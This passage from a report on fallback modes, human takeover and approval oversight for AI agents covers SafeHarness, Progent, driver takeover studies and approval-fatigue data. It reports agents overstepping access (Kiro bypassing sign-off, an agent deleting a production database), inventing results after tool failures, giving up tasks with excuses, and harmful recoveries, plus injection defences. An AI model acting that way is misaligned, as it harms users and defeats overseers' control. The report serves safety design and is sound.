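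For example, suppose the invoice agent's access to the bank expires at 16:00. Its fallback, which checks any open payment and closes the batch, takes up to 4 minutes. A payment takes up to 30 seconds, so the agent must start its last one by 15:55:30. At 15:58 it is still within its working hours and has broken no rule, but if a payment went wrong, it might not have time to finish the fallback.

An agent's own actions can also leave it unable to afford its fallback. Suppose a travel-booking agent has a budget of €1,000 and spends €700 on a flight that costs €200 to cancel. The remaining €300 would cover the cancellation fee. If the agent then spends €150 on a non-refundable hotel room, the €150 left is too little to cancel the flight.

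Taking away an agent's authority can itself make a state unrecoverable. If an alarm removes the invoice agent's network access while a payment is open, the agent can no longer ask the bank what happened. A designer can avoid this by giving the fallback code its own credentials and a reserved budget that the agent cannot use.

These three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Engineers can calculate a car's braking distance from the laws of motion, but nobody has comparable equations for a company's accounts. The bank's status service may also be down when the fallback needs it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that even in control engineering, the way engineers characterise the recoverable region limits safe switching. Agent developers can only estimate this region, so they should allow a generous margin.

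### SafeHarness: removing tools level by level

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds degraded modes into an agent's *harness*, the software that passes information to the model and executes its tool calls. It sorts tools into five risk tiers, and each level of degradation removes the riskiest remaining tier.

| Level | Tools the agent may still use |
|---|---|
| 0 | all |
| 1 | read, write, execute and network tools |
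| 2 | read, write and execute tools |
| 3 | read and write tools |
| 4 | read-only tools |

Before each tool call, a set of rules gives the call a risk score from 0 to 1. The harness approves calls below 0.3 and blocks those at 0.7 or above. A second model judges the calls in between. If it is uncertain, a further check asks whether the call came from the user's request or from hostile text. If this check finds an attack, the harness restores the latest checkpoint and moves up one level. If the second model judges a call unsafe, the harness also raises the level but does not roll back. After five consecutive safe steps, the level falls by one.

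Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 safety-critical tasks with simulated tools. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes and three agent designs, under five kinds of attack and without attacks. Among runs that produced a meaningful response, the share that were unsafe was 14 to 24 percentage points lower than for an unprotected agent across the six combinations of mode and design. In the simplest design, where a single model alternates between reasoning and acting, this share fell from 51.2% to 28.7% in the non-reasoning mode, while the share of tasks with a meaningful response fell only from 95.3% to 94.3%.

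The results were less favourable for a design in which a second agent criticises the first. The counts below were calculated from the published rates and cover the no-attack condition, again in the non-reasoning mode.

| Safeguard | Safe | Unsafe | No meaningful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 73 | 37 |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 127 | 59 | 14 |
| SafeHarness | 95 | 44 | 61 |

Safe runs include correct refusals, because almost two-thirds of the tasks in the full benchmark should not be carried out. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate in this design to blocked unsafe actions. Consistent with this, SafeHarness had 29 fewer unsafe runs than no safeguard and 24 more runs without a meaningful response. The safety policy in the prompt produced 32 more safe runs than SafeHarness, but also 15 more unsafe ones. Which is better depends on how much worse an unsafe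 run is than one without a meaningful response. In the single-model design, SafeHarness did better on both measures, with 131 safe and 61 unsafe runs, compared with 117 and 75 for the prompt.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of removing tools, because the filters, checks, rollbacks and degradation levels all operated together. They also show little about restoring tools, because the single-model agent had at most five steps per task. If each step contains one tool call, as in the published algorithm, a run that triggered a degradation ended before the agent could complete five safe steps.

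### Progent: a response for each forbidden call

SafeHarness removes whole categories of tools, whereas Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, set rules for individual calls. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on the values passed to it, for instance allowing messages only to the user's own account. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. Each rule also specifies one of three responses to a forbidden call:

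- end the run
- ask the user to decide
- return a message to the agent, which then continues.

Ending the run is acceptable only if the agent has left nothing half done, and asking the user works only if the user is available. Returning a refusal message lets the agent keep working, but it also lets the agent look for another route. Progent's default message, for example, explains the refusal and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments.

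A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If an email turns out to contain a to-do list, for example, the agent may need permission to post a message. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

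The system automatically applies any rule change that removes authority or leaves it the same, but a change that adds authority needs approval. The agent's authority therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if hostile text misleads the model that writes the rules. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, so this requirement need not overwhelm a user.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent against hostile text hidden in tool results. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark, while agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are for a careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to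 0%.

This is good evidence for limiting individual calls, but it covers only part of what a fallback needs. The experiments used the returned message by default and did not compare the three responses. They also measured resistance to attacks, not behaviour after an ordinary fault. Progent does not stop an agent from making a bad choice among permitted calls or from giving a wrong answer in text.

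### When should the agent get its authority back?

SafeHarness automatically restores an agent's authority after five safe steps, which are weak evidence that the agent will use that authority safely. If steps are independent, an agent that completes five without a violation could still have a violation rate of up to about 45% per step (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 safe steps in a row. The agent also completes these steps without the tools it would regain. An agent that can only read files has little opportunity to misuse a delete command, so its safe steps do not establish that it would delete the right files.

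Restoring authority too early can make the system switch back and forth between levels of authority. Suppose an agent commits a violation whenever it has network tools and behaves well without them. If it regained them after five safe steps, it would commit a violation every sixth step, or 10 in 60 steps. Doubling the wait after each repeat violation would reduce this to 4. Changing levels can also interrupt a task, so it is safer to change them only between tasks or when nothing is half done, unless harm is already under way.

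Simplex systems have the same problem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stabilise under the trusted controller before the advanced one can take over again. It uses a minimum waiting time, based on the average *dwell time* between switches, to determine when switching back is safe. For an agent, stability might mean that the outcome of every request is known, the records agree and the cause of the alarm is gone.

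How an operator can confirm that the cause of a failure is gone depends on the cause. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests cutting off a failing service after, for example, five consecutive timeouts and then testing it every 30 seconds. If the bank's interface was slow, it is reasonable to use it again after it promptly answers a few harmless queries. Those answers would be irrelevant if the agent had tried to pay the wrong supplier, because the fault would lie in the agent's decisions.

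After a fault of that kind, *ARC-2* (2026) proposes a gradual return. The agent first plans actions that a person must confirm before they take effect, then works under full supervision for a set period and on set tasks. Before it regains its authority, an audit must find the cause of the original fault and confirm the remedy. An agent whose authorisation was revoked also needs new certification under current conditions. *ARC-2* gives a good reason for allowing agents to return: if every suspension were permanent, operators would have an incentive to hide problems instead of correcting them.

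*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that if mistakes are easy to undo, developers may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. The paper therefore argues that every rollback should permanently affect later decisions about how much to trust the agent, even if it undid all the mistake's effects. A simple version would count an agent's rollbacks over several months and require a longer supervised period after each one.

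A simulation in *SCOPE-DT* (2026) illustrates how much delay full suspension can add for agents that work with digital twins, which are software models of physical systems. Suspending everything never restored authority too early, but it restored authority an average of 28.98 seconds after the system was ready. The paper's own method, which tracks which parts of the system depend on one another, reduced the delay to 4.20 seconds and restored authority too early in 0.93% of cases, compared with 5% to 11% for three alternatives. The researchers generated the recovery times from a separate model for each method, so these figures partly reflect their assumptions.

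### A smaller model is a different agent

Operators can also degrade an agent by replacing its model. AWS recommends a chain of substitutes for when the main model is unavailable, such as the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed by the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. This keeps the service running, but the agent was validated with the original model, so a substitute puts it outside its validated conditions even if its tools and tasks stay the same.

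In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 6.8% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o would have made the agent almost six times as vulnerable. With Progent in place, the rates were 1.0% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Enforced limits therefore make switching models much less risky in this respect, although they do not make the replacement any better at the task.

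A substitute that takes over partway through a task also inherits the mistakes in its predecessor's work. *Recovery-Bench* tests how agents handle this by starting them with the files and action histories of failed runs. Models performed quite differently in these tests than from a clean start. GPT-5, for example, was relatively weak on fresh tasks but did significantly better in recovery. A developer should therefore test a backup model on interrupted tasks as well as new ones. Until those tests exist, it makes sense to give the substitute less authority than the original.

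Users need to know about any such change so they can judge how far to rely on the answer. AWS lists silent loss of quality as a design mistake and advises notifying users whenever quality drops. In the fault experiments by Iannillo and colleagues, one agent converted units from memory without calling a tool, and another answered a question about academic conferences from memory after its tools had failed. Both received high scores because the model happened to know the answers. An exchange rate or stock level given from memory could look just as good but be months out of date.

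A useful notice identifies the missing function, the time it failed and the effect on the result, as in "The price service has not responded since 14:10, so these prices are from yesterday." The agent should also attach this information to the result in a form that software can read, since another agent may use the result.

### Should the agent choose its own fallback?

An agent that continues after a fault often has to decide how to do so, and *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured how often such decisions cause harm. The study examined recorded runs on AppWorld, a benchmark on which agents write blocks of code that can change several things at once. If a block fails partway, some of its changes have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and continues.

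In a sample covering ten models, Trofimov and Novikov confirmed 145 such partial executions and could determine the outcome of 143. In 30 of these, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate of such harm at 24.6%. Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated an effect, while the others deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule for detecting repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm. The failures arose from the agents' own code, which makes this stronger evidence about ordinary use than experiments with injected faults.

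An improvised route can also omit a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check. Both routes achieve the user's goal, but only the first keeps the safeguard.

Agents can also be too cautious. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that models, especially GPT-5, sometimes abandoned tasks after temporary tool errors and justified giving up instead of trying an alternative. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), two models had to handle an interrupted change that had not taken effect. With the original instructions, one model completed the change in 11 of 288 runs and the other in 28 of 288. With clearer instructions, both completed it in all 288 runs, and neither caused an unauthorised or duplicate effect.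 Much apparent poor judgement may therefore result from instructions that don't tell the agent what its fallback is.

These findings favour a fixed list of fallbacks, written and tested in advance. The agent should choose among them only when several are acceptable. If the scanner fails, for instance, the list might permit a second approved scanner or a handover, but not an upload. Software outside the model should enforce the limits, because a limit the model applies to itself is only as reliable as the model. Zhang and Liu add that a recovery decision is useful only if it reaches the component that executes actions, and that an agent can keep requesting recovery without making progress. The same software should therefore limit the number of recovery attempts.

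### Is a restricted agent better than a stopped one?

One objection to degraded modes is that a restricted agent may do a task badly. Stopping the agent can also do harm. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) observes that it can leave legitimate obligations unfulfilled. But people can usually see that work is missing, and they may not notice work that was done badly.

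Suppose the invoice agent loses its permission to pay and can only prepare payments for the approver. Each draft saves €2 of staff time. A share e of the drafts contain an error, the approver misses one error in ten, and each missed error costs €2,000. Continuing is worthwhile only if

€2 > e · 0.1 · €2,000, or e < 1%.

With these invented figures, even a mode in which the agent cannot pay anyone is worse than stopping if more than 1% of its drafts are wrong. If a careless approver misses half the errors, the limit falls to 0.2%.

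Whether the agent can stay below such a limit depends on the fault. The agent can prepare drafts as accurately as before if the bank's payment interface is down but the invoices and purchase orders are intact. But if the accounting system returns only half its records, the drafts may be wrong, and removing the permission to pay would not correct them. Across all the faults Kaynar and colleagues injected, agents recovered correctly in 45.6% of runs. The rate rose to 56.3% when a monitor sent corrective messages, but that is still far too low for unsupervised work on accounts.

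The objection therefore holds for faults that cast doubt on the agent's data or judgement, and for modes that nobody has tested. In those cases the agent should stop once it has dealt with anything it cannot leave half done. The objection is much weaker when the fault removes only one function. Developers can test the resulting mode in advance by disabling that function and measuring e. SafeHarness has five levels to test in this way. Progent's rules can differ from task to task, so its developers could test only a sample of the possible restricted modes.

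## When can a person take over, and what does that person need?

Most of the fallbacks described so far rely on a person at some point to check a draft, phone the bank or decide whether an agent may have its tools back. Whether that person can help depends on how much time they have and how well they understand the situation, both of which driving researchers have measured.

### How long does a driver need?

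Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants (*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, 2019). These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had little reason to hurry.

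The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of one factor at a time.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time allowed instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
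| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| An audible request instead of a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. The other results are better supported, and they suggest that holding a phone delays a driver's takeover much more than watching a film on a fixed screen does.

Drivers who are given more time to take over respond later, but they do not necessarily take over less well. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that outcomes improve as the time allowed rises above the time the driver needs. Experiments often allow 7 seconds, but drivers in one of them still had low awareness of the situation. The studies reviewed recommend between 5 and 15 seconds. On average, the driver's first input came 2.65 seconds into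 the recommended time, leaving a further 6 seconds. Much longer warnings add little safety, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

Average times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individuals may take much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds, and about 1% would need more than the 10 seconds after which a car under UN Regulation 157 may begin to stop.

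### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Researchers disagree about when manual driving begins. Some count it from *motor readiness*, for example when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others count it from the first conscious input, which they usually infer from a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. According to Liang and colleagues, the time to motor readiness barely changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. This time is therefore a poor measure of whether the driver has understood the traffic.

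The second measure is better but still indirect, since a driver can turn the wheel 2 degrees in the wrong direction. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show that a takeover was safe, because the quality of a takeover also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding. Researchers therefore also measure what happens afterwards, such as how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to an obstacle.

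Regulation 157 accepts eye movements as one sign that a driver is available. Liang and colleagues consider gaze a strong predictor of how quickly a driver will respond, although poor lighting or an obstructed camera can make it hard to measure. Methods for detecting a driver's mental state are less mature. Gaze is reasonable evidence that a driver can respond soon, but it does not show that they know what is around them, such as a motorcycle beside the car.

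Almost all of these measurements come from simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator realism, which is somewhat reassuring, but five studies are too few to settle how simulators compare with roads. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. Those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner who has been watching a film would take over.

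Simulators cannot reproduce real danger or months of uneventful commuting. Participants in an experiment generally expect something to happen, and they took over one second faster the second time they had to. A driver on the road may go a year before the first takeover.

### How people lose control of software agents

A person who takes over from a software agent may have to work out from a screen what it did over the past hour, whereas a driver can look up and see the road. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 overlapping kinds of interaction failure, such as agents exceeding their task or users being unable to see what an agent was doing. In 453 incidents the system had low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each of its contributions. In the other 242, the system led the work and people only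 delegated, approved or observed. Four of the 12 kinds of failure bear directly on taking over.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 | more than 170 applications went live with an access check that worked backwards |
| People saw the failure but had no time to prevent its effects | 6 | 54 | a coding agent deleted a production database in about nine seconds |
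| Someone tried to stop the system or get a person involved, but did not regain control | 25 | 17 | a telecoms company's bot kept sending out technicians while staff tried to stop it |
| Those affected could not get the result repaired | 22 | 20 | an agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the place |

These counts reflect what people reported, so they do not measure how often each failure happens. High autonomy was involved in 90% of the cases with no time to intervene, but in only 35% of all the incidents. The database in the table belonged to PocketOS. Nine seconds would be enough for many drivers to take over after a request, but nobody at PocketOS received one.

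An approval step does not guarantee that anyone reviews the action. At Amazon, an agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on its model. The Amazon case supports this, because narrower access would have kept the sign-off in force whatever the model did. But incident reports rarely describe the deployment in enough detail to separate its effects from those of the model.

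*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public problem reports about three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 17 of them, the control the person relied on worked as built, but the person could not see what it covered. For example, one Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular tool. The agent edited files through shell commands instead, and a corrupted file had reached the backups before the user noticed.

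In only three of the 13 episodes, a control failed that the person had understood correctly. In five others, people treated a written instruction as if software enforced it, and in the last five they did not know the agent could do what it did. Showing people what each control covers would therefore have addressed many more of these failures than making the controls more reliable.

None of the reports describes someone noticing the problem before the action began. People noticed during the action in 9 episodes, shortly afterwards in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. The absence of earlier detection is partly due to Yan including only episodes that involved an action with real consequences or a failed attempt to recover, so a problem caught in time was unlikely to qualify. The study is better evidence of how control fails than of how often it fails. One researcher coded all the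 episodes, without a check on consistency.

Attempts to intervene contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. In the rest, nobody tried or the outcome is unknown. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" after the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. In another episode, Codex restarted twice and then displayed an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because the agent might have repeated work that had already had real effects.

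*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 agent systems and distinguishes *interruption*, in which the user pauses the agent, from *takeover*, in which the user does the work directly. The paper notes that both depend on what the software does with an action already under way. It might abort the action, roll it back or finish the current step. The person taking over needs to know which of these happened.

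### How often people approve, interrupt and get asked

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

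The comparison warrants caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had none of their own files at risk. But the gap is very wide, and other evidence also suggests that people approve many actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

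Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This gives little support to the idea that a warning or a training course will make people approve actions more carefully, though it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness.

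Experienced users approve agents' actions automatically more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. This strategy is sensible if they notice problems while there is still time to act, but in more than half of Yan's episodes people noticed only after the damage was done.

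On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. It offers a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and seeks approval before acting in 11%. Answering most of its questions therefore requires understanding the task, which takes longer than clicking "approve".

### Does asking more often make oversight worse?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines *approval fatigue* as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. If every request uses up some attention, asking people to approve harmless actions makes them check dangerous ones less carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this.

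Fatigue can also lead people to switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

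Repeated approvals may be an unreliable sign of trust. Participants interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were short of time. If software gave an agent more authority after each approval, the agent would gain authority fastest when users had the least time to review its requests.

Fatigue explains only some of the missed commands, though. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Halving the number of requests might return a tired reviewer to that level, but the reviewer would still catch only about 17% of them.

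An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry also shows that fewer approval requests do not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had them supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on actions that a model had passed on to them. A third group began by writing rules for whether the assistant could take each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, without asking, had to ask first, or could not take it at all.

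| Design | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user writes rules first | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but the experiment cannot show why they approved so many. Late recruits all joined this group, so the assignment was not fully random.

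Long periods without needing to act can also dull attention. Wang and colleagues cite a driver who had used Tesla's Autopilot for months before a fatal crash. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of his last trip, and he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

The objection is therefore right about constant approvals, but asking less often is only part of the answer. Fixed rules can settle many cases before they reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Keeping an agent inside a *sandbox*, a closed area where it can do little harm, also means it needs to ask a person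 less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer requests in Claude Code.

Anthropic's results also show that a hurried reviewer adds little to a good automated check. The testers blocked only 6 commands that the check had allowed. Stopping a command whenever either the testers or the check objected would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Yet Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, when something may be going wrong. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, so a person who takes over at that point needs more information than another permission request contains.

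### What a handover must contain

A person who takes over needs to know

- what somebody asked the agent to do
- what it has done, according to records and not only its own account
- what is uncertain
- what nobody can undo
- which decision the person must make, and by when.

Yan's episodes show why the uncertain items deserve their own heading, where the person can see what needs the most care. In one, a component reported an error although another had already completed the change, and the retry created duplicate work. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission requests should show whether an action is recoverable.

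Some evidence suggests that users want this information. In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026), researchers at the software company SAP asked people with professional experience of AI what they expected from agents. In their survey, 95% wanted a human to confirm critical business decisions first. Their design criteria also include a clear statement of the input the agent needs, reports of completed work and an activity log. The study recorded preferences but did not test whether these features lead to better decisions.

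The invoice agent that received no reply from the bank after payment 83 of 200 could send the following handover (the details are invented). The decision comes first because the approver may read only the first lines.

| Item | Message to the approver |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Phone the bank and ask whether it has paid invoice 4417 (€3,000, payment reference 83). If it has, mark the invoice as paid. If it has not and will not, approve one retry with the same reference. |
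| Answer by | 15:30 today. The invoice is due today, and the bank accepts payments until 16:00. |
| Task | Pay the 200 supplier invoices in today's batch, up to €5,000 each. |
| Done | The bank has confirmed 82 payments, €151,300 in total. The list is attached. |
| Uncertain | The agent sent payment 83 at 14:10 and received no reply. The bank's status service showed "processing" at 14:12 and 14:22. |
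| Cannot be undone | The 82 confirmed payments, and payment 83 if the bank has made it. |
| Current state | The agent has stopped and can no longer make payments. The other 117 invoices are unpaid, and none is due before Friday. |
| If you do not answer | Your deputy receives this message at 15:30. If neither of you answers by 15:50, invoice 4417 stays on hold until tomorrow and the company may owe a €40 late fee. |

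Ordinary code should fill in the amounts, times and payment status from the payment journal, and the model can explain what they mean. In the fault experiments described earlier, some agents reported invented results after a tool failed. A false "not paid" in this message could lead the approver to pay €3,000 twice.

The message also gives the approver a task they can do. It states which fact is missing, how to find it, and what to do with either answer, whereas "Payment error, continue?" would leave them to guess. If the bank cannot answer, the invoice stays on hold.

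### How many people does it take?

Suppose 100 agents each ask for help once every two hours, and each answer takes six minutes. That makes 50 requests an hour, and each takes a tenth of an hour, so the work is

50 × 0.1 = 5 hours per hour.

Five people are then fully occupied, with no time for breaks. If requests arrive at random, the five can't keep up and the queue grows, because they can't make up the time lost in quiet spells. The next table uses a standard queueing formula (Erlang C), which assumes random arrivals and answer times that vary around an average of six minutes.

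| People | Share of time spent answering | Requests that must wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | eventually almost all | grows without limit |
| 6 | 83% | 59% | 3.5 minutes |
| 7 | 71% | 32% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 20 seconds |

Six people seem to be enough if a wait of a few minutes is harmless. Each person answers about eight requests an hour, and so reaches the fiftieth request after about six hours. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen that many requests blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands. The experiment's requests took seconds to answer, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason to rotate staff during the day.

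The calculation fails if the agents have a problem in common. If a shared service breaks and all 100 agents ask for help at once, six people who each take six minutes per request will need 96 minutes to answer the first 96. The last four agents will get an answer after 102 minutes. To answer everyone within 12 minutes, the operator would need 50 people. San Francisco's robotaxis had the same difficulty when a power cut made many of them request help from remote staff at once.

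Grouping requests that share a cause helps more than hiring more people to answer them. If all 100 agents have stopped because one bank's interface is down, one person can make one decision for all of them. The software must check that the cause is the same, because a wrong decision would affect all 100 agents. It makes sense to answer the remaining requests in order of deadline.

### When nobody answers

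An agent must not treat silence as approval. A person may be silent because they agree, are asleep or have 90 other requests ahead in the queue, and the agent can't tell which. Every request therefore needs an expiry time and a default action the agent can take without a person. Under Regulation 157, a car likewise stops itself if the driver never responds.

The simplest arrangement is to make the situation safe before asking. The invoice agent has already stopped when the approver receives its message, so silence costs at most a late fee. An agent in the middle of a task may not have that option. Suppose an agent has charged a customer but needs an answer before it can order the goods. The shop holds the price for 30 minutes, and a refund takes 5 minutes to process. The request must expire at

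t(expiry) = t(harm) − t(fallback) = 30 − 5 = 25 minutes,

after which the software refunds the customer. If 100 such agents ask at once, six people can answer only 24 of them within 25 minutes, and the other 76 customers receive refunds. In a surge, the default is the usual outcome, so it needs as much care as the normal procedure.

Waiting can also do harm. An agent that forwards urgent complaints cannot hold them until its supervisor returns, so its owner has to decide in advance which default does less damage, perhaps forwarding every complaint to a second team without sorting them. The owner also needs a rule for approvals that arrive after circumstances have changed. If the supervisor approves the order after the refund has gone out, the software should reject the approval and ask again if necessary.

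A person can serve as the fallback only if they are available, informed and able to act in time. The chance that all three hold is

P(available) · P(informed | available) · P(acts in time | available and informed).

With invented values of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is about 0.68, so the fallback fails in almost a third of cases even though each condition looks acceptable by itself.

To act, a person also needs the right access. In one of Yan's episodes, Codex Desktop blocked deletions that the user had explicitly authorised. The user was present, but had set it never to ask for approval, so it gave them no way to approve the deletions.

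An operator can check some of this before a run begins. The invoice agent requires an approver who has responded within the last 30 minutes, and its software can confirm that this person has access to the bank. If the approver is about to board a two-hour flight, the plan should name the deputy for those two hours. If the deputy is away too, the agent should prepare payments but not send them.

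## How can a developer show that a fallback works, and what do the rules require?

An operator can check before a run that the approver is available and has access to the bank. To check the rest of the fallback, somebody has to deliberately put the agent outside its validated conditions. Ordinary test scores show little about whether the fallback works. If an agent leaves its conditions in one run out of 500, a test of 1,000 ordinary runs includes about two that require the fallback, and the agent could fail both and still score 99.8%.

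An agent's ordinary score is also a poor guide to how well it copes when its tools fail. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same 114 retail customer-service tasks, with working tools and with faulty ones. Five of the models had similar scores when the tools worked.

| Model | Tasks completed with working tools | Tasks completed with faults |
|---|---|---|
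| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.9% | 56.1% |

GLM-4.7 ranked second of the five with working tools and fourth with faults. With so few tasks, differences of 5 to 7 percentage points may be noise, but the gap between 16% and 56% is far larger.

Even the right-hand column measures completed tasks, so an agent that stopped safely counts as a failure, just like one that invented an answer. To find out whether the fallback works, a developer has to measure it directly.

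### Five measures

- *Exits detected*: of the runs in which the agent left its validated conditions, the share in which the monitor or the agent noticed.
- *Time to a safe resting state*: the time from the exit until the system passes the four tests for a resting state (no action with an unknown outcome, consistent records, no live authority, and a person informed).
- *Harm left behind*: the duplicate payments, lost data or unmet obligations that remain once the fallback has ended.
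- *Needless stops*: of the runs that stayed within the conditions, the share in which the agent stopped anyway.
- *Handovers answered in time*: of the requests sent to a person, the share that received a correct answer before they expired.

Suppose a company tests its invoice agent in 1,000 runs and causes an exit in 300 of them. The results below are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exits detected | 285 of 300 (95%) |
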